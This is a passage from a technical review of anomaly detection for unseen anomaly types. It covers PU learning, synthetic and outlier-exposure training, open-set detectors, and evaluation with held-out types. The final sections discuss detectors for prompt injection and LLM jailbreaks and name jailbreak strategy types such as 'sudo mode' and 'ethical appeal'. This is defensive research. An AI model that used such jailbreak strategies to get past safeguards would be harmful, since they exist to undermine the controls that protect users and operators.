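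Each hidden anomaly in the unlabelled data trains the autoencoder to reconstruct anomalies of that type. The subtracted term has the opposite effect, and if $a$ is correct, the two cancel on average. The autoencoder is then effectively trained to reconstruct normal data well and the labelled types of anomaly poorly. Like the ABC, it should therefore flag most unfamiliar inputs.

A new anomaly type that is hidden in the unlabelled data but absent from the labelled anomalies gets no such push. PUAE then learns to reconstruct it, and PUSVDD learns to place it near the centre, both with weight $b$, just as the PU classifier learns to classify it as normal.

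The same group applied the correction to image generators in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (2025). When 10% of the unlabelled training digits were odd, an ordinary diffusion model produced odd digits too, while the corrected model produced even ones. The group says a few labelled examples are enough because unwanted images are less diverse than normal ones. Anomaly detection usually can't rely on that assumption.

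### Eight image data sets

Takahashi and colleagues compared their detectors with eight others. In the four data sets with ten classes, class 0 was always the unseen anomaly, each of the other classes was the normal class in turn, and the remaining eight were known anomalies. Each training set had 4,500 unlabelled normal images, 250 labelled known anomalies and 250 unlabelled known anomalies mixed in with the normal images. The test sets had up to 1,000 normal images, 500 known anomalies and 500 unseen ones.

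The other four data sets grouped their classes differently. In CIFAR100, nature-related classes were normal, human-related classes were anomalies, and people were the unseen type. The medical sets contained images of colon tissue, retinas and kidney cells.

The researchers set $a$ to 0.1 because a tenth of all training images were anomalies. But half of those anomalies were labelled, so the true share of anomalies in the unlabelled data was 250 out of 4,750, or about 5%. The subtraction therefore removed about twice as much as the hidden anomalies contributed. This did no obvious harm, since PUSVDD did best with $a$ near 0.1 on most of the data sets.

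The table gives AUROCs. All columns except the first are for the unseen type.

| Data | PU classifier, known | PU classifier | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | PUAE | PUSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.943 | 0.901 | 0.842 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.924 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.662 | 0.708 |
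| Objects (CIFAR10) | 0.703 | 0.683 | 0.497 | 0.724 | 0.639 | 0.811 |
| Nature (CIFAR100) | 0.630 | 0.452 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.671 | 0.573 |
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.647 | 0.749 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Retinas (OCTMNIST) | 0.565 | 0.712 | 0.965 | 0.774 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| Kidney cells (TissueMNIST) | 0.628 | 0.638 | 0.493 | 0.629 | 0.574 | 0.697 |

Takahashi and colleagues write that conventional PU learning "cannot detect unseen anomalies" because its boundary lies between normal data and the known types. The CIFAR100 result supports this. The PU classifier had an AUROC of 0.630 on the known types but 0.452 on people, so it ranked people as slightly more normal than the nature images. A plain autoencoder, which used no labels, had an AUROC of 0.665.

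On most of the other data sets, though, "cannot" is too strong. The PU classifier scored 0.965 on the unseen digit. On the unseen type, it beat Deep SVDD in five of the eight data sets and the autoencoder in five. Its lead over Deep SVDD was less than 0.01 on clothing and kidney cells. In four data sets it did better on the unseen type than on the known ones.

On the retina images, the PU classifier scored 0.712 on the unseen disease and the autoencoder scored 0.965, but this gap is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. The PU classifier scored only 0.565 on the retinal diseases it had trained on, so it had learned little about any anomaly. The unseen disease was also easier than the known ones for all ten detectors.

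The number of known anomaly types probably explains much of this. Eight of the ten digits were labelled as anomalies, and they lie on many sides of the normal digit, so a classifier's boundary has to nearly surround it. The unseen 0 is likely to fall outside that boundary, perhaps near a 6 or an 8. The blood-pressure classifier had known anomalies on one side only, as did Lau and colleagues' intrusion classifiers, each trained on a single family of attacks.

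The variety of known types matters as well as their number. In CIFAR100, the human-related classes other than people are presumably mostly manufactured things, such as furniture and vehicles. A classifier could separate these from plants and animals by shape or texture, and in both respects a person may look more like an animal than like a chair. Takahashi and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also used only one unseen class per data set, so their results can't show how often a PU classifier fails on new types in general.

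PUSVDD detected the unseen type better than the PU classifier on all eight data sets, which is better evidence for modelling normal data than the claim that the classifier "cannot" detect unseen anomalies. PUAE beat the PU classifier on only four of the eight. PUSVDD also beat Deep SAD, its counterpart without the subtraction, by 0.012 to 0.080.

Takahashi and colleagues attribute these gains to removing contamination, but PUAE's gain may also have another cause. The ABC, which is PUAE without the subtraction, scored within 0.004 of the plain autoencoder on every unseen type, so its 250 labels had made little difference. The ABC's loss pushes only weakly on anomalies that the network already reconstructs badly, whereas the subtracted term pushes at a constant rate of 0.1, however large the error. PUAE might therefore beat the ABC even on clean data, but Takahashi and colleagues didn't test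 this.

Labels also did not always help detect the unseen type. An isolation forest trained without labels scored 0.961 on the unseen colon tissue, compared with 0.835 for PUSVDD. On the unseen retinal disease, the plain autoencoder was the best of the ten detectors.

All the hidden anomalies in these experiments were of known types, so the results don't show how well PUAE and PUSVDD perform when the hidden anomalies include a new type. Moving some images of class 0 into the unlabelled training data would test that.

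## Training on synthetic and unrelated anomalies

A binary classifier classifies low blood pressure as normal because its training data contain no anomalies in that range, and PU learning does not fill that gap. To fill it, Lau and colleagues draw random points from the whole input space, label them anomalous, add them to the known anomalies and train an ordinary classifier. A hospital could do the same by inventing readings anywhere between 40 and 200, without knowing anything about illnesses other than high blood pressure. Some of the invented readings will fall among the normal ones.

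### A floor under the anomaly density

Suppose a share $\tilde s$ of the training anomalies are real ones with density $h_-$, and the rest are spread evenly over the input space. In units where the even spread has density 1, the density of the whole anomaly class is

$$h_2(x)=\tilde s\,h_-(x)+(1-\tilde s).$$

The density $h_2$ never falls below $1-\tilde s$, so the likelihood ratio $h_1/h_2$ stays bounded even where both real groups are rare. If half of the hospital's training anomalies are spread evenly from 40 to 200, $h_2$ is at least 1/320 throughout that range, and the ratio never exceeds 13.

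| Reading | Ratio, known anomalies only | Ratio, half synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | about 290 million | about 1/21,000 |
| 90 | about 730,000 | about 1/7 |
| 120 | 90 | 12 |
| 135 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 1/90 | 1/52 |

At a ratio threshold of 1, this classifier accepts readings from about 97.4 to 136.2 and flags everything else. This range depends on how many of the anomalies are synthetic.

| Synthetic share of anomalies | Readings accepted | Normal flagged | Known caught | Unseen caught |
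|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | all below 135.0 | 6.7% | 93% | about 3 in a million |
| 10% | 91.2 to 135.2 | 6.6% | 93% | 55% |
| 50% | 97.4 to 136.2 | 6.5% | 92% | 77% |
| 90% | 100.2 to 138.2 | 5.8% | 88% | 85% |
| 100% | 100.7 to 139.3 | 5.4% | 86% | 86% |

The top row is the binary classifier and the bottom row is a one-class detector. In the rows between them, a small share of synthetic anomalies is enough to bound the normal region on the lower side while barely reducing recall on the known type. If the hospital lowers the threshold of the half-synthetic classifier until it flags 5% of normal patients, the classifier catches 90% of the known anomalies and 73% of the unseen ones. At the same false positive rate, the binary classifier catches 91% of the known anomalies and almost none of the unseen ones, and the one-class detector catches 85% of each.

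The range of the synthetic readings also affects detection. Spreading them from 0 to 300 leaves fewer near the normal data, and at a threshold of 1, recall on the unseen type falls from 77% to 68%, while false positives fall to 5.3%. Lau and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 in the training data and draw synthetic values from that range. A test case outside the range can be flagged automatically, although this never happened in their experiments.

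### A smoother function to learn

Lau and colleagues give a second reason for adding synthetic anomalies, which concerns what the network has to learn. Count a normal case as +1 and an anomaly as −1. The average label at a point $x$ is then

$$f(x)=\frac{s\,h_1(x)-(1-s)\,h_2(x)}{s\,h_1(x)+(1-s)\,h_2(x)},$$

where $s$ is the share of normal cases, and the best classifier labels $x$ normal when $f(x)$ is positive.

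In one of their examples, known anomalies occupy the lower half of a range from 0 to 1 and normal data the upper half. Each density is a triangle that falls to zero at the midpoint. With no synthetic anomalies, $f$ jumps from −1 to +1 at the midpoint. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot approximate $f$ across the whole range with an error smaller than 1.

If the classes are equally common and half of the anomalies are synthetic, $f$ instead climbs gradually from −1 at the midpoint, crosses zero at about 0.53 and peaks at 0.78 in the middle of the normal data. A network can approximate such a function to any desired accuracy. However, the smoothing puts 1.6% of normal cases, those at the two thin ends of the triangle, on the anomalous side.

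Lau and colleagues use this to prove that the error of a suitable network approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow. Ignoring logarithms, the gap shrinks in proportion to

$$n_{\min}^{-\frac{\alpha(q+1)}{d+\alpha(q+2)}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest of the numbers of normal cases, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies. The number of features is $d$, $\alpha$ measures how smooth $f$ is, and $q$ measures how rarely cases lie close to the boundary.

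The guarantee is too weak to explain results on real data. The network-traffic data have 119 features. With $\alpha=q=1$, the bound's exponent is 1/61, so halving the bound takes about $2\times10^{18}$ times as much data. The theory also requires layers of more than $10^{51}$ units, while the experiments used 678, and it requires at least 18 layers. Networks with 8 and 17 layers scored exactly at chance on every attack type because training stalled.

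The jump in $f$ also doesn't prove that a classifier trained without synthetic anomalies will do badly on the groups it trained on. It removes the guarantee of good performance, but a classifier needs only to output the right sign, and networks often learn to do this easily when the groups are well separated. The low-density argument is the stronger reason to expect synthetic anomalies to improve detection of unseen types.

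### Results on attacks, patients and products

Lau and colleagues ran experiments on network traffic from NSL-KDD, thyroid and heart measurements, photographs of factory products, and harmful text. The image and text detectors worked on the outputs of frozen pre-trained networks. The researchers usually trained on normal data and one known type of anomaly, adding as many synthetic anomalies as there were real training cases. For text, they used one harmful collection from each of five categories and three times as many synthetic points as real ones.

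The known network attack is privilege escalation in the paper's results table but remote access in its text. The table is probably right, because the known type was chosen for having the fewest training examples, and privilege escalation is by far the rarest attack in the test set, with a chance AUPR of 0.007 against 0.218 for remote access.

The table below gives the AUPR on each attack type for the plain classifier and the two methods from earlier sections that combine labels with a model of normal data.

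| Detector | Denial of service | Probes | Remote access | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |
| Classifier | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Classifier with synthetic anomalies | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| ABC | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.546 | 0.226 |
| ABC with synthetic anomalies | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.507 | 0.054 |
| Deep SAD | 0.899 | 0.871 | 0.391 | 0.058 |
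| Deep SAD with synthetic anomalies | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.520 | 0.018 |

Synthetic anomalies lifted the classifier from below chance to well above it on denial of service and probes. They also seem to have cost it some accuracy on the known type, though that score varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.146. (Lau and colleagues list privilege escalation among the known types that improved, which their own table contradicts.)

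ABC and Deep SAD, trained without synthetic anomalies, did better on the same two unseen attacks but much worse on the known type. Both penalise normal cases that stray from a learned profile, so they tend to flag unfamiliar traffic. On this data, Deep SAD or ABC might be the better addition for a security team that already has a good filter for known attacks, while a team that wants a single detector would probably prefer the classifier trained with synthetic anomalies.

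Across all five collections, the synthetic points improved the classifier on 19 of 24 unseen categories. Fourteen of the 24 are products from the same factory benchmark, so that benchmark weighs heavily in the count, and some of its products left little room to improve. In the thyroid data, the AUPR on the unseen illness rose from 0.565 to 0.817. The plain classifier's standard deviation there was 0.465, meaning it sometimes worked and sometimes failed completely, so much of the gain was in reliability.

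A classifier with band-shaped units also improved on 16 unseen categories and tied on three. DROCC, a method that searches for difficult synthetic anomalies near the normal data, improved on 19 and tied on three. The ABC improved on 18, but 14 of those were factory products. Deep SAD improved on only nine. Lau and colleagues suspect that random anomalies dilute the signal from real ones in methods built on autoencoders.

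### Seventy points in 119 dimensions

Random points can't fill a space with many features. Splitting each of 100 features into a low half and a high half gives about $10^{30}$ combinations, and 70,000 synthetic points cover almost none of them. Yet when Lau and colleagues varied the number of synthetic anomalies in the network data, which have about 70,000 real training cases, very few were enough.

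| Synthetic anomalies per real case | Denial of service | Probes | Remote access | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.553 | 0.298 |

About 70 random points produced nearly all of the gain. Since so few points can't have marked out the region of each unseen attack, they more likely changed how the network extrapolates. Without them, the loss doesn't penalize the network for scoring inputs as more normal the farther they are from the known anomalies. A few scattered points in unfamiliar places add that penalty, and the network then treats the space between them as anomalous too. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

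The result also means that a detector's score on synthetic anomalies is a poor predictor of its score on real ones. In validation, the classifiers separated synthetic and known anomalies from normal data almost perfectly, but some of them did badly on unseen types of harmful text. Lau and colleagues therefore used the synthetic points to train the network and to decide when to stop training, but not to estimate recall.

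### Multiplying two detectors together

It might seem simpler to leave the classifier alone and put a one-class detector in front of it. The one-class detector, trained on normal data and known anomalies together, would estimate whether a case is familiar. The classifier would then separate familiar normal cases from familiar anomalies:

$$P(\text{normal})=P(\text{familiar})\times P(\text{normal}\mid\text{familiar}).$$

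Lau and colleagues built nine detectors this way, pairing each of three one-class methods (a one-class support vector machine, an isolation forest and Deep SVDD) with each of three classifiers (a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network). On the network and text data, all nine performed at chance on both known and unseen anomalies. The paper reports, without giving figures, that rescaling the scores before multiplying them didn't help.

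Lau and colleagues' explanation is that the first stage separates unseen anomalies from normal data and known anomalies, when the useful distinction is between normal data and everything else. This can't fully explain the result, because the same formula works for blood pressure, where a reading of 70 is unfamiliar and a reading of 150 is familiar but anomalous. A plain neural network had an AUPR of 0.609 on the known attack, so multiplying by the other score must have destroyed a useful ranking. Several of the scores aren't probabilities, as they acknowledge, and one that varies widely can dominate the product. The experiment is good evidence against multiplying such scores, but it doesn't rule out simpler rules, such as flagging a case when either detector does.

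### Unrelated photographs as anomalies

Random points work well as training anomalies for tables of measurements, but a random image is coloured static, which a network can tell from a photograph without learning anything about objects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed using a large collection of unrelated internet photographs as the anomalies, a technique they called outlier exposure.

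This technique produced the strongest evidence against the view that a detector needs a closed boundary around normal data. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, which followed a 2020 preprint, compared an ordinary classifier with a hypersphere classifier on the same outliers. The hypersphere classifier is a variant of Deep SAD. For an input with representation $\phi(x)$, it sets

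$$p(\text{normal}\mid x)=e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2},$$

so normal data must gather around one point. The ordinary classifier only has to place normal data on one side of a flat surface.

In each test, one image class was normal and the others were unseen anomalies. The outliers for the small photographs of objects came from a set of 80 million web images, from which the researchers had removed the test collection and a related one. The table gives the mean AUROC.

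| Images | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Best earlier detector, no outliers | Hypersphere classifier, with outliers | Ordinary classifier, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects | 0.648 | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| Larger photographs, 30 classes | 0.611 | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Bird species | 0.590 | – | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Textures | 0.568 | – | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Clothing | 0.863 | – | 0.873 | 0.864 |
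| Digits | 0.976 | – | 0.982 | 0.984 |

The ordinary classifier beat every detector trained on normal images alone on the first two collections, and a closed boundary did not improve the results. About 256 outliers, rather than millions, were enough for it to beat the earlier best result on the larger photographs. It overtook the hypersphere classifier with only 8 outliers on the small photographs and about 32 on the larger ones and the birds.

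These results fit the likelihood-ratio argument better than they seem to. A classifier fails on unseen types when the density of its training anomalies differs too much from that of future ones. Here the training and test anomalies are both photographs of miscellaneous things, although they share no classes, so outlier exposure gives the classifier a much better $h_2$ than either one known type or a uniform distribution. The theory didn't predict how few examples a deep network needs to learn $h_2$.

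The figures are also averages over all the unseen classes, so they could hide losses like those Ye and colleagues found on particular types, although a mean above 0.95 limits how large or common such losses can be.

### Where unrelated images stop helping

The advantage disappears when the unrelated images don't resemble the anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues trained detectors for factory defects using a large set of everyday photographs as outliers. The hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 0.70 and the ordinary classifier 0.66, against about 0.99 for PatchCore, which compares parts of each image with stored parts of normal images. Adding more photographs made almost no difference.

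On the digits and clothing, the hypersphere classifier did well with a single training outlier, while the ordinary classifier needed many to match it. Both needed more outliers when the normal class combined many categories, such as every kind of object except airplanes.

The choice of outlier matters most when there are few. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier image for each class of small photographs. The ordinary classifier's mean AUROC ranged from 0.316 with the worst images to 0.699 with the best, and the hypersphere classifier's from 0.433 to 0.777. They judged each image by its effect on the test score, so nobody could pick out these images in advance. The worst images often had colours similar to those of the normal class. Earlier work found that outliers close to the normal data were the most useful, but Liznerski and colleagues suggest that this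 may not hold when there are very few outliers.

Pre-training can replace the outliers entirely. The same group used CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, to compare how well a picture matched "a photo of a" followed by the normal class and how well it matched "a photo of something". Without any training on the task, CLIP had an AUROC of 0.985 on the small photographs and 0.971 on the bird species, but only 0.590 on handwritten digits. However, CLIP's training images probably include most of the test objects. Liznerski and colleagues call the trend towards pre-trained networks "somewhat problematic", although they cite a check by CLIP's developers in which removing overlapping images lowered performance very little.

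### Open-set supervised detection

Factories usually have a few photographs of real defects, but none of the types they haven't yet encountered. Open-set supervised anomaly detection is the task of training on normal data and a few labelled anomalies, then detecting both known and unseen types of anomaly. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) introduced DRA, a detector for this task that combines real anomalies, synthetic ones and a comparison with normal examples.

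DRA passes each image through one shared network, whose output feeds four small scoring networks, or heads.

- One head learns to separate normal images from the known defects. It scores each patch of the image and averages the highest-scoring tenth, because most of a defective product looks fine.
- Another head does the same with synthetic defects. DRA makes them by cutting a rectangle out of a normal image, changing its colours and pasting it back in a different place. For medical scans, it uses images from an unrelated medical collection instead.
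- The residual head looks at differences. It subtracts the average features of five normal images from those of the new image, and learns to tell from the remainder whether the image is a known or synthetic anomaly.
- The last head averages the features of the whole image and learns what normal images have in common.

The anomaly score is the sum of the first three scores minus the fourth. The residual head is most like a one-class detector because its input measures how far the image departs from normal examples, but it still learns from known and synthetic anomalies which departures matter.

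Ding and colleagues trained DRA with labelled defects from only one type and tested it on the other types. They compared it with KDAD, which trains only on normal images, and DevNet, which learns from labelled anomalies but not synthetic ones. The figures are AUROCs on the unseen types, averaged over the choice of known type.

| Images | KDAD, no labels | DevNet, 1 label | DRA, 1 label | DevNet, 10 labels | DRA, 10 labels |
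|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.901 | 0.847 | 0.935 |
| Metal nuts | 0.734 | 0.855 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| Fabric | 0.580 | 0.646 | 0.684 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| Solar cells | 0.737 | 0.648 | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.766 |
| Mars rover photographs | 0.644 | 0.511 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.695 |
| Endoscopy | 0.403 | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.822 | 0.844 |

DevNet trained on one labelled defect did worse than KDAD, which uses none, on three of the six datasets, as one would expect if DevNet had learned only that defect. DRA trained on ten labelled defects beat KDAD on all six, but DRA trained on one did worse than KDAD on the solar cells.

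When Ding and colleagues removed their model's heads one at a time, the version that learned only from real defects was among the weakest, especially on unseen defect types. Adding synthetic defects improved detection on most datasets but worsened it on the endoscopy images. They attribute this decline to a mismatch between the synthetic anomalies and real disease.

### Rehearsing with held-out anomalies

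DRA still treats its training anomalies as one group. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* that this makes a detector overfit to them. Their method, AHL, trains the detector to generalise by testing it on anomalies it hasn't trained on.

AHL sorts the normal images into three clusters and builds six small datasets from them, each with one cluster for training and a different one for checking. It splits the known anomalies between the two halves and adds synthetic anomalies to both, using a different technique for each. AHL trains a separate copy of the detector on the training half of each dataset. It then updates a single shared detector using the copies' errors on the checking halves, so that what it learns carries over to unfamiliar anomalies, and gives less weight to copies that generalise badly.

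With ten labelled defects of one type, AHL raised DRA's AUROC on the unseen types by between 0.003 and 0.032 across the same six collections. These gains are about as large as the variation between implementations of DRA. For plain DRA, Zhu and colleagues got 0.968 on metal nuts and 0.822 on endoscopy, while Ding and colleagues had reported 0.945 and 0.844. AHL's 0.854 on endoscopy is only 0.010 above Ding and colleagues' figure.

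KDAD was also a weak baseline. Zhu and colleagues compared AHL with PatchCore too, this time with ten labelled anomalies drawn at random from all types.

| Images | PatchCore, no labels | AHL, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factory products | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| Solar cells | 0.916 | 0.850 |
| Fabric | 0.783 | 0.925 |
| Mars rover photographs | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Brain scans | 0.754 | 0.977 |
| Endoscopy | 0.494 | 0.880 |

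The AHL paper claims that AHL substantially outperforms both detectors trained without labels, which is true for most of the collections but not for the factory products or the solar cells. On the factory products, even a version of DRA trained on examples of every defect type reached only 0.984. The labels helped most on medical images and fabric, where distance from normal examples seems to identify anomalies poorly. The test anomalies include known types, so the table can't show whether AHL would beat PatchCore on unseen defects alone.

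### Three-dimensional scans and time series

Work in 2026 extended the task beyond photographs. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, collected three-dimensional scans of washers, screws and other parts from real production lines. On average, a defect covers only about 1.2% of a part's scanned points. Their method, Open3D-AD, adds synthetic dents and bumps to the known defects. It then stores 1,000 typical local shapes from normal parts and 1,000 from anomalous ones, after discarding the anomalous shapes that look most like normal ones. If $s_N$ and $s_A$ are the weighted distances from a point on a new part to the closest stored normal and anomalous shapes, the score is

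$$(1-0.3\,s_A)\,s_N,$$

and the highest score on the part is its anomaly score.

When trained on five labelled defects, Open3D-AD had a mean AUROC of 0.844 on these parts, against 0.671 for the best adapted version of DRA or DevNet. With ten, its AUROC was 0.827, so more labels didn't help. The formula is weaker on unseen types because, if two points are equally far from normal, the one farther from the known anomalies gets the lower score. At $s_N=1$, for example, a point that matches a known defect scores 1, while a point with $s_A=2$ scores 0.4. How large this gap is in practice depends on the features.

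Synthetic anomalies are harder to make for time series, because altering normal data can produce examples that are either unrealistic or almost normal, and a classifier learns little from either. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMPACT* that image techniques such as flipping can turn a heartbeat recording into a pattern that no heart could produce. Other changes, such as a short moving average, may barely alter the long-term pattern.

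Their method chooses which normal cases to alter by estimating how much each training case matters. It trains a first model with weights $\theta$, then uses

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

to approximate how giving the training case $z_i$ a little more weight would change the loss $L$ on a validation case $z_t$. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the total over the validation cases is positive, $z_i$ makes the model worse. When such a case is labelled normal, IMPACT assumes it is a hidden anomaly and changes its label. It makes synthetic anomalies by altering the remaining normal cases that help the model least, on the theory that these lie near the boundary.

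PU learning counts a new type of anomaly hidden in the unlabelled data as normal, and relabelling addresses this problem. IMPACT could in principle find such cases and use them as training anomalies. However, it finds them only through their effect on the validation loss, which may be small if the validation cases include nothing like the new type. Zhou and colleagues report that IMPACT beats existing detectors across several levels of contamination.

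## Testing whether a detector catches unseen anomalies

To measure how a detector handles unseen anomalies, researchers remove every example of one or more anomaly types from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and test it on the missing types. They repeat this with other types held out and report a separate score for each.

The more common test is to shuffle all the data and set some aside. Every anomaly type then appears in both the training and test data, so the test measures only how well the detector recognises new examples of known types. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) ran both tests on a classifier for prompt injections, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model processes. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split. When the researchers withheld three attack types from training, accuracy fell to 75.5% on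 a test where those types made up most of the attacks. The random split was also easy because the prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

If the anomalies in a held-out test come from one source and the normal cases from another, a detector can pass just by recognising the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) guards against this by leaving out whole data sets. The researchers trained classifiers on 18 data sets of attacks and harmless prompts. With random splits, the pooled AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than when they held out one data set at a time. Another classifier correctly identified which data set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, which suggests that a detector could easily learn the source instead of the attack.

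Reporting each anomaly type separately also requires type labels, which many data sets lack. Han and colleagues didn't know the types of the real anomalies in their tabular data, so they had to use artificial ones to compare detectors on particular types.

### The general and hard settings

Ding and colleagues, who built the DRA detector, defined two ways to choose the labelled anomalies for open-set detection. In the general setting, researchers draw a few examples at random from all the anomaly types and remove those examples from the test set. This imitates a factory that has some defective parts but doesn't know how many kinds of defect they cover. The test set may or may not contain unseen types, and a single score covers all the types in it.

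In the hard setting, all the labelled anomalies come from one type, and the test set contains no anomalies of that type. The score therefore measures detection of unseen types only. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) describes the usual rotation, in which each type is used in turn as the labelled one, so a dataset with five types gives five pairs of training and test sets. The researchers skipped types with only one to five examples because those were too few to train on.

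Zhou and colleagues tested IMPACT, their detector for time series, in both settings. The table shows the AUROC of several detectors on recordings of epileptic seizures.

| Detector | General setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| IMPACT without its training for unseen types | 0.826 | 0.609 |
| WSAD-DT | 0.787 | 0.600 |
| DRA | 0.725 | 0.577 |
| NCAD | 0.698 | 0.697 |

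In the general setting, Zhou and colleagues gave each detector ten labelled anomalies of every type, so the test had no unseen types. It therefore barely tests the part of IMPACT meant for unseen types. Removing that part lowers IMPACT's score by 0.003 in the general setting and by 0.148 in the hard one. WSAD-DT, another detector that uses labels, ranked second of eight in the general setting and fifth in the hard one.

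The gap between the two columns isn't due only to new anomaly types, because the hard setting also supplies fewer labels in total. Its scores are averages, which hide differences between labelled types. On the same recordings, Deep SAD's AUROC was 0.750 with one type of seizure labelled and 0.536 with another.

### Holding out one jailbreak type at a time

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on each of five types of jailbreak prompt in turn. The detector was BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained further to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Their two main sources contained 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts.

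Only some of the jailbreaks were labelled with the strategy they used, so Hawkins and colleagues trained classifiers on those and used them to label the rest. They then moved all the prompts for one type of jailbreak into the test set and trained BERT from the start on the other types plus ordinary prompts, keeping the ratio of jailbreaks to ordinary prompts the same as in the original data. They did this for each of five types and left out the others, which had too few examples.

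For comparison, they also ran 30 random splits, with every type in both the training and test sets. BERT had a mean AUROC of 0.997 on these and missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. The table gives the results for the held-out types.

| Held-out type | AUROC | Accuracy | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Superior model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Sudo mode | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
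| Simulated jailbreaking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 8% |

These are good results for a binary classifier on types it never trained on, and they are evidence that such classifiers don't always fail. The last column is still the most informative. BERT's miss rate on ethical appeals was almost five times its miss rate on jailbreaks in the random splits, yet its accuracy was 0.99. Only about one prompt in ten was a jailbreak, so missing 8% of the jailbreaks lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

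Hawkins and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the types. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking belong to one family, so when one was held out of training, the other two remained. Ethical appeal was the most distinct type, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that more distinct strategies are harder to detect. This is plausible, but only one of the five types was clearly distinct. A stricter test would hold out the whole family at once.

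The machine-made labels probably also made the test easier than it looks. The classifiers that assigned them were only a little over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the held-out type may have stayed in training under another label. Hawkins and colleagues ran only BERT on the held-out types, so the study can't show whether a detector trained on ordinary prompts alone would have done better or worse.

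### What a pooled score hides

If a test set contains several types, a random anomaly belongs to type $t$ with probability $w_t$, the type's share of the test anomalies. Since the AUROC compares a random anomaly with a random normal case, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_t w_t\,\text{AUROC}_t.$$

In the blood-pressure example, the binary classifier has an AUROC of 0.983 on patients with high pressure, the known type, and 0.017 on patients with low pressure, the unseen type. The one-class detector has 0.967 on both. If a share $u$ of the sick patients in the test have low pressure, the classifier's pooled AUROC is

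$$0.983\,(1-u)+0.017\,u=0.983-0.966\,u.$$

This stays above 0.967 as long as $u$ is under about 1.7%.

| Unseen share of test anomalies | Binary classifier | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| 1% | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| 10% | 0.886 | 0.967 |
| 27% | 0.726 | 0.967 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.967 |

At a share of 1%, a hospital that compares only the pooled scores would choose the classifier, which misses almost every patient with low pressure. The 27% row matches the share of new attack types in the test set that Severo and colleagues used. Even at that share, a reader who saw only the pooled score of 0.726 might think the classifier is mediocre on both groups, when it is excellent on one and useless on the other.

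Whoever assembles the test set determines the share of each anomaly type, and those shares may be unrelated to how often each type will occur in use. Separate scores for each type let readers apply their own weights. Pooled recall also depends on these shares, so comparisons of recall need a separate figure for each type too. One such comparison is the relative scoring bias, which is the change in recall when a detector gains labels.

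Wilkie and colleagues report known and unseen attacks in separate tables. One of their measures, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of a given attack class. In the blood-pressure example, the classifier's FPR@95 is about 9% for high pressure and practically 100% for low pressure, while the one-class detector's is about 18% for both. Calculating FPR@95 requires examples of the class, so it can compare detectors only after such examples have been collected.

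### Tuning on the held-out types

A held-out anomaly type can influence a detector without entering the training data. If researchers choose the network's size, learning rate or stopping point by looking at the score on the held-out type, that score will be too high.

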